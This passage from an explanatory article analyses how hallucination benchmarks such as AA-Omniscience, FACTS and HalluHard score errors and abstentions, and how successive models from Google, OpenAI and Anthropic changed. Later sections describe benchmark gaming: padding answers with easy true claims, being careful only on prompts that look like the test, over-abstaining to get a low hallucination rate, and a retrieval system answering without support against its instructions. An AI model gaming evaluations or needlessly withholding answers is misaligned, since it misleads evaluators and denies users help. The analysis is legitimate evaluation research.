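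The last 25 errors would remain even if the model correctly judged its chance of being right on every question. A penalty harsh enough to prevent them would also make it withhold 475 right answers. The model would need more knowledge, better reasoning or a reliable source to correct those errors or to answer the questions it declines. If a search engine raised its chances on the 200 middling questions from 60 to 95 per cent, and it still judged its chances correctly, it could answer 700 questions instead of 500. It would make 35 errors instead of 25, but it would give 190 more right answers, and its score would rise from 400 to 560.

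## What happened after leaderboards began to penalize errors?

In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues released their preprint, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a leaderboard that deducts a point for each wrong answer. If binary scoring causes hallucination to persist, models released since then should make fewer errors, mostly because they abstain more. Their results are an imperfect natural experiment, because all the large developers faced the new leaderboard at once, which leaves no comparison group, and they were improving their models in many other ways.

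### How the new leaderboards count "I don't know"

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the preprint as a reason for penalizing errors. Their test had 6,000 short questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without search, and their net score is

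100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero, and the confidence target is 50 per cent. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty. At launch only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth.

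In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test now makes up 10 per cent of the Index and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent. The other 85 per cent comes from eight tests of programming, science, office work and general knowledge.

A second new leaderboard does not penalize errors in its main score, which is average accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four tests, which Google runs with the data-science site Kaggle. They cover questions about images, questions to answer from memory, questions that need a web search, and requests about a supplied document. For the memory test, the researchers also report how often models decline to answer, and acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy. OpenAI's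 o3 beat GPT-5 on that test by 57.0 to 55.7 per cent, although o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-5 about 31. If each wrong answer had lost one point, GPT-5 would have led by 25 to 16.

None of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey appears to have made an error penalty its main metric. Artificial Analysis dropped three of them from the Index: MMLU-Pro in January 2026, GPQA in September and Humanity's Last Exam in October. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that prompts models to state their confidence but still awards points only for right answers. So far, the reform has mostly meant adding a new test alongside tests of the old kind, which Kalai and colleagues expected to have little effect.

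### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. It is the share of the remaining responses that are wrong answers, rather than abstentions or partly correct answers. The number of errors per hundred questions is this rate multiplied by the number of those hundred questions the model didn't get right.

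The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The model therefore failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of those, or about 37. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for April 2026 gives the same accuracy and a net score of 20, which matches 57 − 37. The website Live in the Future claimed 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57, but the true ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

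The rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of every hundred questions, GPT-5.5 gets 37 wrong and another six neither right nor wrong, so its rate is 86 per cent (37 of 43). If it learned the answers to three of those six, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise to about 93 per cent (37 of 40). At today's weights, this would lower its position on the Index, because the fall in its non-hallucination score would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy. The net score doesn't fall when a model improves in this way.

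Still, the Index does reward abstaining. If GPT-5.5 had declined to answer every question it got wrong, it would have gained about 4.3 points at today's weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led the Index by only 3 points when it came out. A program that always says "I don't know" would earn 5 of the 15 points available for this test, against 6.4 for GPT-5.5.

### How successive models changed

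If developers changed their models in response to the penalty, wrong answers should have turned into abstentions while the number of right answers stayed about the same. The change should have begun only after developers could see the new scores, appeared on other tests too, and been largest at companies that used the penalized score to choose or advertise their models.

The table gives results per hundred questions, calculated from published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for the newest models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test launched in October 2026. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

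| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
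| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Google's models come closest to the expected pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered hardly any more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it made about half as many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon reduced errors to about five per hundred, again with only a small gain in correct answers. Better knowledge can't explain these drops in errors, so Google must have made its models abstain more often, at least on questions like these.

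It is less clear whether the timing fits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the leaderboard by March 2026, two months after the test joined the Index, so Google would have had to react quickly. Google's own FACTS leaderboard had ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, although it declined only 1.4 per cent of the memory questions. The company reduced guessing even though the headline score it had just published rewarded guessing.

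OpenAI's models changed differently. GPT-5.5 made 12 fewer errors per hundred questions than GPT-5, but only because it had more knowledge. When it lacked the right answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong one, even though the prompt advised abstaining. Artificial Analysis likewise attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge. The test had been part of the Index for three months by then, and GPT-5.5 still came first, so a model that guesses nearly every time it lacks the answer can lead even a ranking that penalizes errors.

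OpenAI also reduced guessing with GPT-6 Astra, but later than Google did. On its September 2026 page, Artificial Analysis gave Astra a net score of 44. Three Claude entries ranked highest for accuracy, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65 per cent, and it made no more than about 21 errors per hundred questions. A model with 65 per cent accuracy and GPT-5.5's hallucination rate would have made about 30.

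Anthropic's results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple effect of scoring. Claude 4.1 Opus led the leaderboard on the day it opened, which Artificial Analysis (2025) credited to the model's low hallucination rate. The model's caution can't have been a response to the leaderboard's score, which didn't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer errors, but Claude Fable 5.1, from a different line of models, made slightly more than Opus 4.7 even though it answered many more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 73 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, twice the rate of Opus 4.7. Anthropic released it even though its errors took 24 points off its score, and it still finished one point behind the leader in September.

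### What else changed

Artificial Analysis also changed the test. It replaced the grading model in January and again in August 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, with the easiest ones removed, and the company warns against comparing its scores directly with the old ones. The revision is unlikely to explain most of the drop in Gemini 4 Carbon's errors, because most models scored lower on the new version, and Fable 5.1, which appears on both, gained only three points.

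The models are also run at different settings. Many of the leading results come from models at their highest reasoning effort, which most users never select. Anthropic's newest entries include a "fallback" to another model, which may have supplied some of the answers. The published data also contains mistakes. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had given about 31 wrong answers per hundred at launch. The zero is more likely to come from missing data than from the model declining every question it would have got wrong.

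None of these changes accounts for Google's shift from guessing to abstaining. A change in post-training probably does, but Google could have made it in response to the leaderboard, customer complaints or published research. An internal record of a team changing a reward to improve the penalized score would be much better evidence that the leaderboard was the cause. Anthropic's use of a net score in its own 2026 reporting suggests that a developer now considers penalized scores when judging its models, though Fable 5.1 shows that a company can track errors without minimizing them.

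### Products that can look things up

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search, but many products rely on it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, the August 2026 test, shows how much difference search makes. The researchers asked three commercial systems 1,000 questions, three times each. They gave every system the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question, and applied their undisclosed four-point penalty.

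The researchers also looked for answers that didn't come from the documents. For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries" and counted any answer to them as an error, even a correct one, because a product meant to work from a customer's documents should have declined. The last column below shows scores without that rule, so only false answers lose points.

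| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100, as published | Score per 100, false answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with documents | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 86 | 87 |
| Gemini, with documents | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 79 | 85 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with documents | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 77 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | −193 | −193 |

OpenAI's system also ran on GPT-5.4. Access to the documents cut that model's errors from about 55 to 2 per hundred and also led it to decline fewer questions. No error penalty could do both. However, the researchers had already found a suitable document for nearly every question, which made the search much easier than it would be on the open web.

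Gemini was the most accurate of the three products, but *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports that OpenAI's product ranked first at every error penalty from one to nine points, and that CustomGPT.ai overtook Gemini at nine. These results partly depend on the canary rule. If only false answers lose points, Gemini leads narrowly at a penalty of one and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at nine, by about 70 to 67. The researchers all work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They also released their data, so anyone can check the effect of the rule.

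In 54 attempts at the canaries, Gemini's system answered 53 times and was wrong 20 times. OpenAI's answered 12 times and was wrong 6 times, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times and was wrong 3 times. Eighteen questions are too few to distinguish OpenAI's system from CustomGPT.ai's, but Gemini's clearly tended to answer without support, even though it was instructed to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer. CustomGPT.ai's system declined most often, although it never received that instruction, because its platform doesn't accept one with each request. Companies selling similar products in the same month had evidently made very different choices about when their systems should answer.

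### Long answers with many claims

The questions in all these tests call for a single fact. A lawyer is more likely to ask for a summary of the case law on a topic, then follow up with questions about particular rulings. *HalluHard* (2026) tests conversations like this, using 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each starting a three-turn conversation. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails a check or the source doesn't support the claim.

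The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in more than 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent without search. Newer models may do better, but search didn't bring errors close to the level in the retrieval-product test. An early mistake in a conversation can also carry over into later turns. If the first reply invents a court case, a summary of the ruling in the second reply will be invented too.

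A single abstention score doesn't suit replies that make many claims. Suppose a reply makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Under a confidence target of 50 per cent for the whole reply, the model should abstain, although on average 19 of its 20 claims would be right. Most users would rather have the reply with the doubtful claims marked or left out.

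Scoring each claim separately would avoid this, but the model would then control the number of claims. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses three, each extra claim that is 99 per cent likely to be true adds 0.99 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.96 points on average, so a model could raise its score by padding a legal summary with common knowledge. Padding also helps if the score is the share of claims that are false, because 20 extra true claims turn 4 errors in 20 into 4 in 40. The grader also has to decide whether an invented case and the three sentences that describe it count as one error or four.

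The image test on the FACTS leaderboard deals with padding by having people list the essential facts in advance. A response earns its point only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing that the graders know to be true. One model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but got no credit because it said the artist's black signature was white. This rule discourages careless detail, but because the scoring is still binary, that nearly perfect description gets the same zero as a refusal to describe the picture.

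Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule in a test of legal work called Harvey LAB-AA. A document earns nothing if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that is unsure about a citation can therefore protect its score by leaving it out, provided the task doesn't require it. But if the whole task depends on the citation, making one up scores no worse than leaving it out.

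Graders are also less reliable on long answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their automated judge with human annotators on the image test. The annotators agreed with only about 63 per cent of the judge's contradiction labels, and the judge missed about 22 per cent of the responses that the annotators found contradictory. Under a heavy error penalty, more than a third of the deductions would be undeserved. Training a model against such a judge might make it write less, because each additional true sentence would risk a deduction.

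### How a better score can mislead

The easiest way to get a low hallucination rate is to answer very little. In September 2026 the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters (Artificial Analysis gives the next-lowest as 12 per cent). A model that small can't hold much specialist knowledge. If it answered 5 questions per hundred correctly, a 1 per cent rate would mean about one error and 94 abstentions. Almost nobody would find it useful, yet its net score would be 4, close to the best score at the leaderboard's launch.

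Excessive abstention is harder to spot in a strong model. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4 per cent, but it isn't among the top three by net score. This implies that it got at most about 48 per cent of the questions right, compared with 59 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and failed to fully answer about half. It may know less than Carbon, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. Asking it for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini, would show which.

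In the retrieval study's pilot runs, a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures were abstentions on questions whose answers were in the text it had retrieved. In the main test, it declined far more often than OpenAI's system and gave about eight fewer right answers per hundred questions, but no fewer wrong ones. The two systems ran on different underlying models, so we can't attribute all of the difference to caution.

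A model can also improve on one test without improving much elsewhere. AA-Omniscience always asks for a short fact and advises the model to abstain if it isn't confident, so a developer could train a model to be careful only when a prompt looks like that. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this. When version 1.1 launched, models' scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. A larger gap later would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions, but a model that had learned to recognize the format would do equally well on both.

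Penalized scores are already inconsistent between tests. The last column shows results from the FACTS memory test with one point subtracted for each wrong answer, counting every response as wrong unless it was correct or the model declined to answer.

| Model | AA-Omniscience, net score | FACTS memory test, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −10 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | between 0 and 5 | −2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | −4 |
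| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | −25 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than their predecessors on AA-Omniscience but much worse on the FACTS questions. OpenAI can't have tuned GPT-5.1 to AA-Omniscience, because it released the model a week before the leaderboard opened. The results more likely differ because the two tests used different reasoning settings, or because the advice to abstain affected some models more than others. Anyone who had seen only the AA-Omniscience scores would have concluded that both companies were reducing hallucination.

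The large fall in errors between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore needs checking on tests that look nothing like AA-Omniscience. A good start would be to test both models on HalluHard's conversations and on plain factual questions with no advice about abstaining. If Carbon also made far fewer false claims on those tests, while making about as many true ones, Google would have taught it something more general than how to do well on one leaderboard.
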